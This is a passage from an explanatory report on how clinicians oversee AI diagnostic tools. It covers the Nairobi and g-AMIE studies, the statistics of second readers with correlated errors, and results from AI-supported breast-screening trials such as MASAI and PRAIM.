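Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. WEMU nevertheless reported a 23% decrease, based on an odds ratio of 0.77 adjusted for the clinic and the officer who treated each patient. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. The ratio's confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

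The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was a lot to expect from advice on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The officers in the control group may also have been unusually good. Penda had offered the first version of the tool at all its clinics in 2024, so many of these officers had probably used it, and anything they learned from it would narrow the gap between the groups.

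Six Kenyan family physicians judged 2,000 sets of notes and found appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often in the AI group. This is encouraging, but the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes and lets them copy its suggestions, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, which provide the most direct evidence of how well the officers oversaw the tool. It considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their decision was justified in only 284 cases. Of the other 716 decisions, at least 521 must have rejected some or all of the advice, because the officers followed it fully only 195 times. Their main failing was to disregard good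 advice, whereas the mammography experiments mostly showed readers accepting bad advice or relying on the absence of a mark.

None of the serious adverse events appeared to result from the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Its results may also not apply in richer countries, where care is already better, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

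### Approving the advice before the patient sees it

A hospital could instead let the AI talk to the patient but withhold its advice until a physician approves it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call this asynchronous oversight, because the physician does not have to be present during the conversation. They tested g-AMIE, a system from Google, where nearly all of them work.

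The system takes the patient's history by text. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to distinguish between them. A separate program checks each message and removes any individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or a recommended test. When the conversation ends, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. The physician sees both next to the full transcript and can edit them, then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

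Vedadi and colleagues tried this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. They compared g-AMIE with two groups who took histories under the same restrictions: primary care physicians with less than five years' experience, and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. More experienced primary care physicians oversaw all three. According to independent physicians, g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the decisions after oversight were also better. The overseers preferred working with g-AMIE.

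The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the less experienced physicians on many measures, possibly because they had more practice at this kind of restricted interview. Doctors normally start to explain and advise during a consultation, so the restrictions probably handicapped the physicians. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not reproduce existing practice and likely underestimates clinicians. They found that oversight took less time than a full consultation, but the consultation times came from earlier work.

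Every group had an overseer, so the comparison shows who prepared cases best but not how much the overseers' review added. The design has a clear advantage over most chatbots because a physician sees the diagnosis before the patient can act on it. The physician can also check the note against the transcript of what the patient said. The transcript is less useful if the AI never asked an important question. The physician would then have to notice the omission and contact the patient, and may not do so when approving dozens of well-written notes in an afternoon.

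### Better training or less review

The results so far can be explained in two ways. One is that clinicians add too little because nobody has taught them how to work with a language model. The best support for this comes from the coaching in Nairobi, where clinicians made fewer errors once they acted on more of the alerts. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of a GPT-4 customised for collaboration. Its researchers designed it partly because poor prompting might have held back the physicians in the 2024 trial. Cusacovich and colleagues also cite recent evidence that training or a structured way of working may matter more than access to the model. Changing whether the doctor or the AI answers first may also help, and so may combining the answers of several physicians and models.

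On the second reading, the model is already better than its reviewers at some tasks, so their changes make the result worse. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer changes 12 of its answers. If four changes correct errors and eight replace right answers with wrong ones, accuracy falls to 86%. This becomes more likely as models improve, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change. But this count weights all errors equally, and a reviewer who catches one missed heart attack may be worth keeping even if she also orders several unnecessary blood tests.

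The usual evidence for the second reading is GPT-4's score of 92% in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but the physicians in that trial were not reviewing its answers. In the simulated consultations, assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to settle the matter. The red alerts in Nairobi are more direct support, since the panel usually agreed with the model rather than the officer. Even there, someone needed to reject the 4% of alerts that an expert panel considered unsafe or inappropriate.

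The evidence therefore better supports training reviewers for ordinary clinical work, provided that they learn when to reject the model's answer as well as when to accept it. The case for removing the reviewer is plausible for a narrower task, naming the most likely disease from a complete written case. A hospital that wants to remove the reviewer there should first compare the model's answers with the reviewed answers on the same patients, counting separately the errors reviewers corrected and the errors they introduced. It should repeat the comparison when the model changes, because most of the trials described here used GPT-4 or GPT-4o and newer models are likely to make different mistakes.

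### What a written case leaves out

A vignette gives every doctor the same facts, which someone has already selected as relevant. In a clinic, a doctor has to discover that the patient stopped taking his tablets or that a baby's heart sounds abnormal. Doing well on vignettes shows that a model can interpret such findings once they are written down. The model may do much worse if a hurried clinician has left them out of the notes, and a reviewer who reads only those notes won't see them either.

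The simulated consultations are closer to real practice because the doctors had to ask their own questions. But the simulated patient and the assistant both ran on versions of GPT-4o, so the patient may have described symptoms in terms that were unusually easy for the assistant to interpret. Real patients ramble, contradict themselves and forget. A simulation also lacks the pressure of a full waiting room, and doctors don't find out a week later that they were wrong.

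Vignettes are also a poor test of decisions that depend on what the patient wants. In the NDTV essay, Parsons imagines two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and chooses treatment because he cannot bear to leave a cancer untreated. The other has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat, and his doctor recommends regular monitoring. A reviewer who checked only whether the AI had diagnosed the cancer correctly would approve both cases without noticing that the men need different plans.

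Evaluations in working clinics can cover more of this. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics assessed both plans without knowing which was which, and the study also used laboratory tests. A hospital could test its own reviewers the same way, with the AI's draft as a third plan.

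## Calculating what a second reviewer adds

A hospital that doubts one clinician will catch enough errors can add a second. The gain depends on how accurate the reviewers are, how the hospital combines their opinions, and how often both fail on the same patient.

To see how much each of these matters, suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 people, 80 of whom have cancer, and each reader has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. These assumed figures keep the arithmetic simple. A reader working alone misses 16 cancers and raises 496 false alarms among the 9,920 people without cancer.

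### Rules for combining two opinions

The calculation is easiest if the two readers' errors are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Each reader misses 20% of the cancers, so both miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%, or 3.2 of the 80. What happens to the cancers that only one reader finds depends on the programme's rule:

| Rule | Cancers missed | False alarms |
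|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 16 | 496 |
| Recall if either reader flags | 3.2 | 967 |
| Recall only if both readers flag | 28.8 | 25 |
| An independent third reader settles disagreements | 8.3 | 72 |

If either reader can trigger a recall, the second reader finds 12.8 more cancers but also raises 471 more false alarms. If both must agree, the programme misses more cancers than a single reader would, because each reader can reject a cancer the other found. Requiring agreement makes sense only where a false alarm does serious harm, such as when the next step is a major operation.

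Arbitration beats the single reader on both counts. The third reader sees only the discordant cases, about 26 people with cancer and 942 without, and misses about five of the 26 cancers. Adding the 3.2 cancers that never reached arbitration brings the total missed to 8.3. Arbitration adds only 968 readings to the original 20,000. These figures depend on the third reader being as accurate on discordant cases as on any others, which is doubtful because cases on which two competent readers disagree tend to be hard.

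### When both readers miss the same cancers

Real readers' errors are rarely independent. If each reader misses a share *m* of the cancers, and their error correlation is *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the result for independent errors, and the second adds the misses that the readers share beyond chance. At *r* = 0 they fail independently, and at *r* = 1 they miss exactly the same cancers. (If their miss rates differ, *m*₁*m*₂ replaces *m*², and the square root of *m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂) replaces *m*(1 − *m*).)

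With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, both readers miss 12% of the cancers, so the "either" rule misses 9.6 cancers instead of 3.2. If the first reader misses a cancer, the second has a 60% chance of missing it too, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. The benefit of the second reader is proportional to 1 − *r*, falling from 12.8 extra cancers found at *r* = 0 to 6.4 at *r* = 0.5 and none at *r* = 1. Even a perfect arbitrator could not catch the 9.6 missed cancers, because films go to arbitration only when the readers disagree.

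False alarms can also be correlated. If *r* is 0.5 for them too, the "either" rule produces 732 false alarms instead of 967, while the "both" rule produces 260 instead of 25.

Readers can make the same errors without influencing each other. Suppose 60 of the 80 cancers are obvious, and each reader finds 95% of them, while the other 20 are subtle, and each reader finds 35%. Each reader still finds 64 cancers, or 80%. But on average both readers miss the same 8.6 cancers, nearly all of them subtle, and the correlation between their errors is 0.42.

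Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, built a model of breast screening on the same idea. In their model, the chance that a reader flags a film depends on the reader's own tendency to flag films and on a property of the film that affects all readers alike. They fitted it to 3.2 million double-read mammograms from three countries. Their data show how far real pairs fall short of independence, if a pair "finds" a cancer whenever at least one reader flags it:

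| | Sweden | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the average reader finds | 63.0% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Cancers a pair would find if errors were independent | 86.3% | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| Cancers the average pair finds | 70.3% | 83.0% | 81.6% |
| Error correlation these figures imply | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The second and fourth rows are rough estimates because they come from applying the formula to the averages in the other two rows. They may also overstate the correlation between readers who work separately, because Gommers and colleagues did not know which second readers were blind to the first reader's decision, and they counted cancers found between screening rounds, some of which may have been invisible on the original film. Still, correlations of this size would reduce the second reader's benefit in the worked example from 12.8 cancers to between about four and seven.

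The gain can be even smaller after a consensus discussion, in which the reader who was right may be overruled. In Dutch screening data, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* found that adding a second reader and a consensus discussion raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. This detected 37 more cancers with 148 more referrals, which many programmes would consider worthwhile.

### When both readers see the same AI output

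Two readers who see the same AI output have another reason to make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI misses 15% of cancers, and each reader finds 85% of cancers when the AI is right but only 45% when it is wrong, a drop similar to those in the mammography experiments. Each reader then misses 21% of cancers overall. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same cancer in 4.4% of cases.

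In fact, both readers miss 6.5% of the cancers, or about five of the 80. The AI misses 12 of the 80, and both readers miss 30% of those, or 3.6. They both miss only about 1.5 of the other 68. So 70% of the pair's shared misses are cancers that the AI also misses, which are the ones the hospital most needs its reviewers to catch. The correlation across all the cancers is only 0.12, so a hospital that looked only at that figure could easily overlook the problem.

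Even this result may be optimistic, because the calculation assumes that only the AI leads the readers to miss the same cancers. If the cancers the AI misses are also subtle, the readers will share more misses than calculated.

Sharing an AI can also make readers' errors less alike, if they would otherwise have made the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked medical trainees new to radiology to classify 30 lung CT scans as benign or malignant, then combined their answers in groups of three by majority vote. Among trainees who never had AI, individuals were right on 67.8% of scans and groups on 70.5%. The groups would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent. With AI on screen during the task, individuals reached 75.5% and groups 82.6%, only 2.3 percentage points below what independent errors would have produced. The AI had probably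 corrected some of the misconceptions the beginners shared.

Trainees who had AI only during their lessons did better individually than those who never had it, but their groups did 6.4 points worse than they would have if members' errors had been independent. The trainees may have learned the same mistakes from the same AI-annotated examples.

These results weaken any general claim that shared AI makes a second opinion worthless. But they count errors on benign and malignant scans together. Trainees whose only AI help was on screen during the task found fewer cancers than unaided trainees (their sensitivity was about eight points lower), and most of their improvement came from fewer false alarms. The study therefore gives little reassurance about the cancers an AI misses. Experienced radiologists may also have fewer misconceptions for an AI to correct.

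### Making the reviewers' errors differ

Blinding is the most direct remedy. In the shared-AI example, suppose the hospital hides the AI output from the second reader, who then finds 80% of the cancers the AI marks and 70% of those it misses. (The 70% is close to what Taib and colleagues measured in readers without AI.) This reader's overall sensitivity is 78.5%, slightly below the 79% of a reader with AI. But the pair now misses 5.0% of all cancers instead of 6.5%, and 16.5% of those the AI missed instead of 30%, because the two readers are less likely to miss the same cancers.

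Blinding stops reviewers from influencing each other, but their judgments still have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of both the value and the limits of blinding. They used recorded decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical, to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement, with neither person having seen the AI's answer. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

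When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, however, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time, slightly less often than a coin toss would. Cases that mislead an AI seem to mislead many people too, even those who have not seen its answer. This is also direct evidence against assuming that a third reader performs as well on discordant cases as on ordinary ones.

Different training and different information can reduce the errors that reviewers still share after blinding. A chest radiologist and a general radiologist may search a film in different ways. A second reviewer with last year's scan can notice that a shadow has grown. Extra information is probably more dependable than different training, because it can reveal a cancer that no amount of skill would find on the original film.

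### When the second reviewer is much weaker

Suppose the second reader finds only 50% of cancers, clears only 80% of healthy people, and makes errors independently of the first. Under the "either" rule, this reader finds eight more cancers but adds 1,885 false alarms. That is about 236 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 37 in the original example, where the second reader was as good as the first. Under the "both" rule, requiring the weaker reader to agree raises the number of missed cancers from 16 to 48.

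A majority vote can miss more cancers and raise more false alarms than a single reader. If two readers this weak join the original reader, the panel misses 28 cancers and raises 556 false alarms, compared with 16 and 496 for the original reader alone. This can happen because the two weak readers outvote the original reader when both disagree with that reader.

Studies of real readers fit this pattern. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooled readings of spine X-rays were more accurate than those of the group's best reader when members were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. In Berger and colleagues' simulations, people did up to 3.3 points worse than with AI advice when a low performer settled disagreements, and 5.6 to 17 points better when a high performer did. A hospital with one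 outstanding specialist should therefore consider having that person settle disagreements. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests the alternative of giving more weight to the votes of more reliable members.

A moderately weaker reader can be a good partner for a strong one. Suppose a hospital has two readers who find 90% of cancers and two who find 70%, all with independent errors. If it pairs the strong readers together and the weak readers together, the pairs miss 1% and 9% of cancers, an average of 5%, whereas mixed pairs each miss 3%. Gommers and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. With random pairing, at least one reader flagged 68.0% of Swedish cancers, compared with 64.7% when readers of similar sensitivity were paired. Deliberately pairing strong readers with weak ones did no better than random pairing.

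### Why each extra panel member adds less

The usual argument for larger panels is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If all members have the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the panel grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties).

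Even if all these assumptions hold, the gains shrink quickly. The second column below shows this for the 80 cancers. The last column uses the mix of 60 obvious and 20 subtle cancers from the earlier calculation, with the same average sensitivity:

| Readers voting | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 20 cancers are subtle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
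| 7 | 2.7 | 16.0 |

In the last column, a panel of three is slightly better than one reader, and a panel of seven is no better than one. A very large panel would miss all 20 subtle cancers, because each member finds only 35% of them and the majority almost always votes "normal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who are usually right can be usually wrong on a particular kind of case, and that adding voters then makes a wrong majority more likely.

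A hospital can miss fewer cancers by requiring fewer votes for a recall. If two flags out of five are enough, the panel misses 8.6 cancers instead of 15.4, though with more false alarms. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) tested both majority voting and such "quorum" rules on mammograms, and both beat single radiologists. A meeting may do better than either if the readers consider reasons as well as votes, since a reader who has spotted a faint shadow can show it to the others.

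Shared evidence also limits how accurate a panel can be, whatever the voting rule. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that when all members judge the same evidence, the reliability of a majority approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the group grows. If five of the 80 cancers look normal on the film even to an ideal reader, a large panel looking at that film will still miss them. Another test would help those patients more than another reader would.

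Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. If three readers made errors independently, they would all miss only 0.6 of the 80 cancers, but with the subtle cancers included, they all miss 5.5. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make the same point about people who consult several AI systems. A user sees a unanimous answer whether the systems are all right or all wrong, and correlated errors can make them all wrong much more often than independent errors would.

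### Estimating the correlation from a hospital's own cases

A hospital that already reads some examinations twice can estimate its readers' error correlation. It needs each reader's own opinion, recorded before any discussion, and a list of patients who turned out to have cancer. Suppose there are 200 such patients:

| | Second reader found it | Second reader missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reader found it | 140 | 20 |
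| First reader missed it | 20 | 20 |

Each reader missed 40 of the 200, so *m* is 0.2. Both missed the same 20, or 10%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 4%. Dividing the 6-point excess by *m*(1 − *m*), or 0.16, gives a correlation of about 0.38.

When both readers clear a film, the patient goes home without a biopsy. A hospital that counts only the cancers its readers found therefore leaves out the 20 patients in the bottom right-hand cell. Each reader then seems to have missed 20 of 180 cancers, for a sensitivity of 89% instead of 80%, and the pair seems to have missed none. The estimated correlation becomes slightly negative, about −0.13, as if each reader caught everything the other missed. The estimate becomes more misleading as the readers share more misses.

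To find the cancers that both readers missed, the hospital has to follow up the patients they both cleared, ideally by matching their names against a cancer registry until the next screening round. A random sample of these patients finds few of the missed cancers, as with cervical smears. In the worked example with *r* = 0.5, a 10% sample would contain about one of the 9.6 missed cancers. A smaller problem with follow-up is that some of the cancers it finds will have grown after the examination. Experts can re-read the original films to judge which cancers were visible, preferably with normal films mixed in so that they don't know which patients later fell ill.

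The estimate will also be imprecise. With 200 cancers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.38 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, and a single pair of readers may take years to see 200 cancers. Gommers and colleagues had the same difficulty even with over three million examinations, and their model predicted disagreements on cancers less well than on healthy women. A hospital will usually have to pool its pairs, but it should separate blinded from unblinded readings, and readings with visible AI output from those without. If it has enough cases, it should also make a separate table for the cancers the AI missed.

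A hospital can do a quicker check, without follow-up, by comparing how often its readers disagree with how often independent readers of the same accuracy would. Sasahara and colleagues call less disagreement than expected a "dissent deficit", and warn that easy cases or unequal accuracy can also produce one. In the Swedish data, readers disagreed on 2.3% of examinations, whereas independent readers with the same average error rates would have disagreed on about 7%. But nearly everyone in a screening programme is healthy, so this comparison mostly detects shared false alarms, and two readers who often disagree about healthy patients could still miss the same cancers.

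## Breast screening: two readers, or one reader with AI

Breast screening is the only field of medicine in which double reading has long been routine and researchers have tested AI against it on a large scale. It suits such research unusually well because the reader makes a single decision, whether to recall the woman for more tests, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether the decision was right. Most of the evidence is observational. Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results by early 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

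### From the first reading to the recall

Countries organise double reading differently. In Germany, the two radiologists read independently and a consensus conference may follow, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. In the United Kingdom, the second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision, and a third reader settles disagreements, according to O'Hare in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. Some British services send only the disagreements to arbitration, while others send every proposed recall. In *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues report a survey of 49 British units and recommend blinded double reading because it gives the best insight into how each reader performs.

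European guidelines recommend double reading to keep sensitivity high, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A programme should therefore check the current guideline and its national screening rules before it replaces a reader with AI.

A second reader finds a few more cancers. A meta-analysis that the MASAI researchers cite suggested that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, a radiologist who does 5,000 second readings a year finds about two additional cancers. Double reading also leads to more referrals of healthy women. In the Dutch screening data, each additional cancer came with four additional referrals. Even with double reading, Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

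Radiologists are also scarce. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030, as reported in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. Researchers have tested three ways of using AI in response:

- The AI decides how many people read each mammogram (MASAI).
- The AI takes the place of one reader (Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD and two studies in the NHS).
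- Both readers stay, and the AI queries a reading of "normal" that it considers doubtful (Germany's PRAIM).

### How MASAI assigned one reader or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found at screening.

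In the AI group, a commercial product called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10, about 7%, went to two. Readers were instructed to recall any woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The few examinations the software could not score received ordinary double reading. In both groups, a reader could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

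The readers could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the readers had to examine the images before switching the marks on. Hernström and colleagues showed the score early to create what they call a beneficial bias. Readers should recall fewer healthy women when they know that cancer is unlikely, and search harder when they know that it is more likely.

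This same influence causes errors in the automation-bias experiments. If the software gave a cancer a low score, only one person would read the mammogram, and that person would already have seen the score. Taib and colleagues found that experienced readers missed more cancers when the software had not marked them, so MASAI could in principle have found more cancers overall while missing some that two unaided readers would have caught.

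### What MASAI found

The last three rows of the table come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
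|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. The 44% figure appears to take consensus meetings into account, since the reading totals match the number of first and second readings plus two for each meeting.

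The gain was smaller in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives those detection rates as 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become better at working with the software, or come to trust it more as recalled women's results confirmed what it had flagged. Chance could also explain part of the improvement. Whatever the cause, a hospital should be careful about judging a new arrangement on its first few months.

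Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. If the software's low scores had led single readers to overlook many cancers, the rate should have been higher in the AI group. It was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that standard.

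The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, including those larger than 20 mm (38, compared with 48 in the control group). These comparisons are only descriptive, but they make it less likely that the new procedure missed dangerous cancers that two readers would have found.

MASAI tested the whole procedure, so its results do not show how much the risk score, the marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest women each contributed. A hospital that used the score to drop the second reader, but left out the other measures, could not assume it would get the same results. The trial also kept two readers for the women most likely to have cancer, so it tested a much smaller change than single reading for everyone.

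### When AI takes the place of the second reader

ScreenTrustCAD covered 55,581 women in Sweden and used AI as a separate reader. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, the examination went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because both radiologists and the AI assessed the same women, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers.

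One radiologist and the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. Hernström and colleagues report a similar gain in a Hungarian study of 15,953 women. Two radiologists and the AI together also did better than conventional double reading, but this saves no time.

ScreenTrustCAD was not randomised, but its paired design compared readings of the same women's examinations. This avoids a common weakness of observational studies, in which the groups being compared might have differed in their risk of cancer. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the study cannot show whether a radiologist would become more or less careful without a human colleague as second reader. The improvement was only 11 cancers, too few to reveal much about which types the AI helped to find.

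Researchers have since tested Google's software as a second reader on past NHS examinations. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that, in services that arbitrate every recall, replacing one of the two original readers with the AI would have raised the detection rate from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000. But the human and AI together would have missed 40 cancers that two humans had found.

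The same analysis shows how much work the AI would have moved to arbitration:

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Total reader time, in equivalent readings | 288,616 | 195,983 |

The number of ordinary readings fell by 46%, but total reader time fell by only 32%. The totals imply that the researchers counted each arbitration reading as taking as long as five ordinary ones. On that basis, arbitration's share of reader time grew from 13% to 32%. Some British services let radiographers, the staff who take the images, do ordinary readings but not arbitration. In such a service, the AI might save mostly radiographers' time while giving radiologists more to do.

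AI can also perform unexpectedly in live use. O'Hare describes a test on 9,266 current cases in London in which the AI flagged more women for recall than the human readers did, and more than the study's target. The researchers changed its settings after two weeks, but its recall rate remained higher. A hospital should therefore run a new product silently on its own examinations before counting it as a reader, as Storey and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

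### Arbitration when one reader is AI

An AI reader that flags more women can improve screening only if the people who settle disagreements keep its correct flags and reject the false ones. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used the records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres, and 22 human readers followed their normal procedure to arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it.

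In one study, one human reader with AI was non-inferior to two human readers in both sensitivity and specificity after arbitration. The arbitrators improved specificity by overruling false alarms from the AI. However, the study used a margin of 5%, so one reader with AI could miss several more cancers in every hundred than two readers would and still count as non-inferior.

MASAI gives some idea of how often people overrule a strong warning, although its readers were not arbitrating between a colleague and the software. The software put 655 examinations in its highest risk category, and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%, rejecting about 400 of the warnings. Most of those rejections were probably right, and Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' final say with keeping false alarms low.

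Wrong rejections are much harder to count, because a woman has no biopsy when arbitrators dismiss a warning about her mammogram. In the NHS research, the AI flagged 25% of interval cancers on mammograms that screening had cleared. To catch these cancers, an arbitrator would have had to accept the AI's flag on an image where human readers had found too little to act on.

This may explain why the estimated gain from the AI was larger than the benefit Warren and colleagues found after arbitration, though the two studies studied different groups of women. Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist who worked on both, told O'Hare that the arbitration findings would help researchers decide how to handle cases that a human reader marks negative and the AI marks positive. A hospital that uses AI as a reader should list these cases and follow the women up separately, so that it knows how many cancers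 its arbitrators dismissed as well as how many false alarms they prevented.

### When AI queries a reading of "normal"

PRAIM, the German study, kept both radiologists. After a radiologist had judged an examination normal, a "safety net" prompted them to review the decision if the software had classified the examination as highly suspicious. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

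The study included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. At least one reader used the AI-supported viewer for 260,739 women, and neither reader used it for the other 201,079. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, in its review of non-randomised evidence, reports that the detection rate was about 18% higher in the AI group and the share of recalled women who had cancer was about 20% higher.

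PRAIM did not assign women to groups at random. If keener radiologists used the AI viewer more often, or if readers used it more for certain kinds of examination, some of the difference would have arisen without the AI. The study's size makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not remove this kind of bias. The study is good evidence that AI can support double reading in ordinary practice, but weaker evidence of how many extra cancers AI finds.

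Its design may still appeal to a hospital worried about shared errors. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the other read the images without being influenced by the software's marks and prompts. But two people still read every examination, so this design is likely to save much less staff time than MASAI's.

An observational evaluation in Scotland also found that AI could increase cancer detection by 10.4% and reduce workload by more than 30%, according to SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). The evaluation team included the software's developer.

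### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Detecting one of these is called *overdiagnosis*, and the woman may then go through surgery and radiotherapy she didn't need. Critics of AI in screening worry that more sensitive software will find more of these cancers.

In the final MASAI results, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the interval cancer rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. By the end of follow-up, doctors had therefore diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group, even though random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number at the start. Chance may account for some of this excess. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have appeared at the next screening round, after it, or never.

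The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper concludes that the additional cancers found with AI suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Of the 21 additional cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, 12 were high-grade and none was low-grade. AI-supported screening also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group.

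The additional invasive cancers are less reassuring, because 33 of the 53 were grade I, the slowest-growing grade. Finding a grade I cancer early can spare a woman more extensive treatment later, but these are also the invasive cancers most likely to have stayed harmless. The evidence fits a mixture of useful early detection and some overdiagnosis, and two years of follow-up is too short to determine the proportions. If the AI group has fewer cancers at the next screening round, most of the excess probably came from early detection. It would take much longer to learn whether fewer women die.

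Overdiagnosis also inflates the sensitivity figures. In MASAI, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it. Even if all 65 excess cancers were harmless and were excluded, the AI group's sensitivity would be about 77%, still above the control group's 74%. But the remaining advantage would come from the difference in interval cancers, which chance could easily explain.

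### How far the results transfer

The main objection outside Europe is that many countries, including the United States, normally use one reader. MASAI compared AI-supported screening with double reading, and nearly all the readings it saved were second readings, which those countries do not do. The AI group needed about 1.15 readings per woman, so adopting the same procedure would give a single-reading programme more work. The programme might also find many more cancers, because single reading is probably less sensitive than double reading, but MASAI did not measure that.

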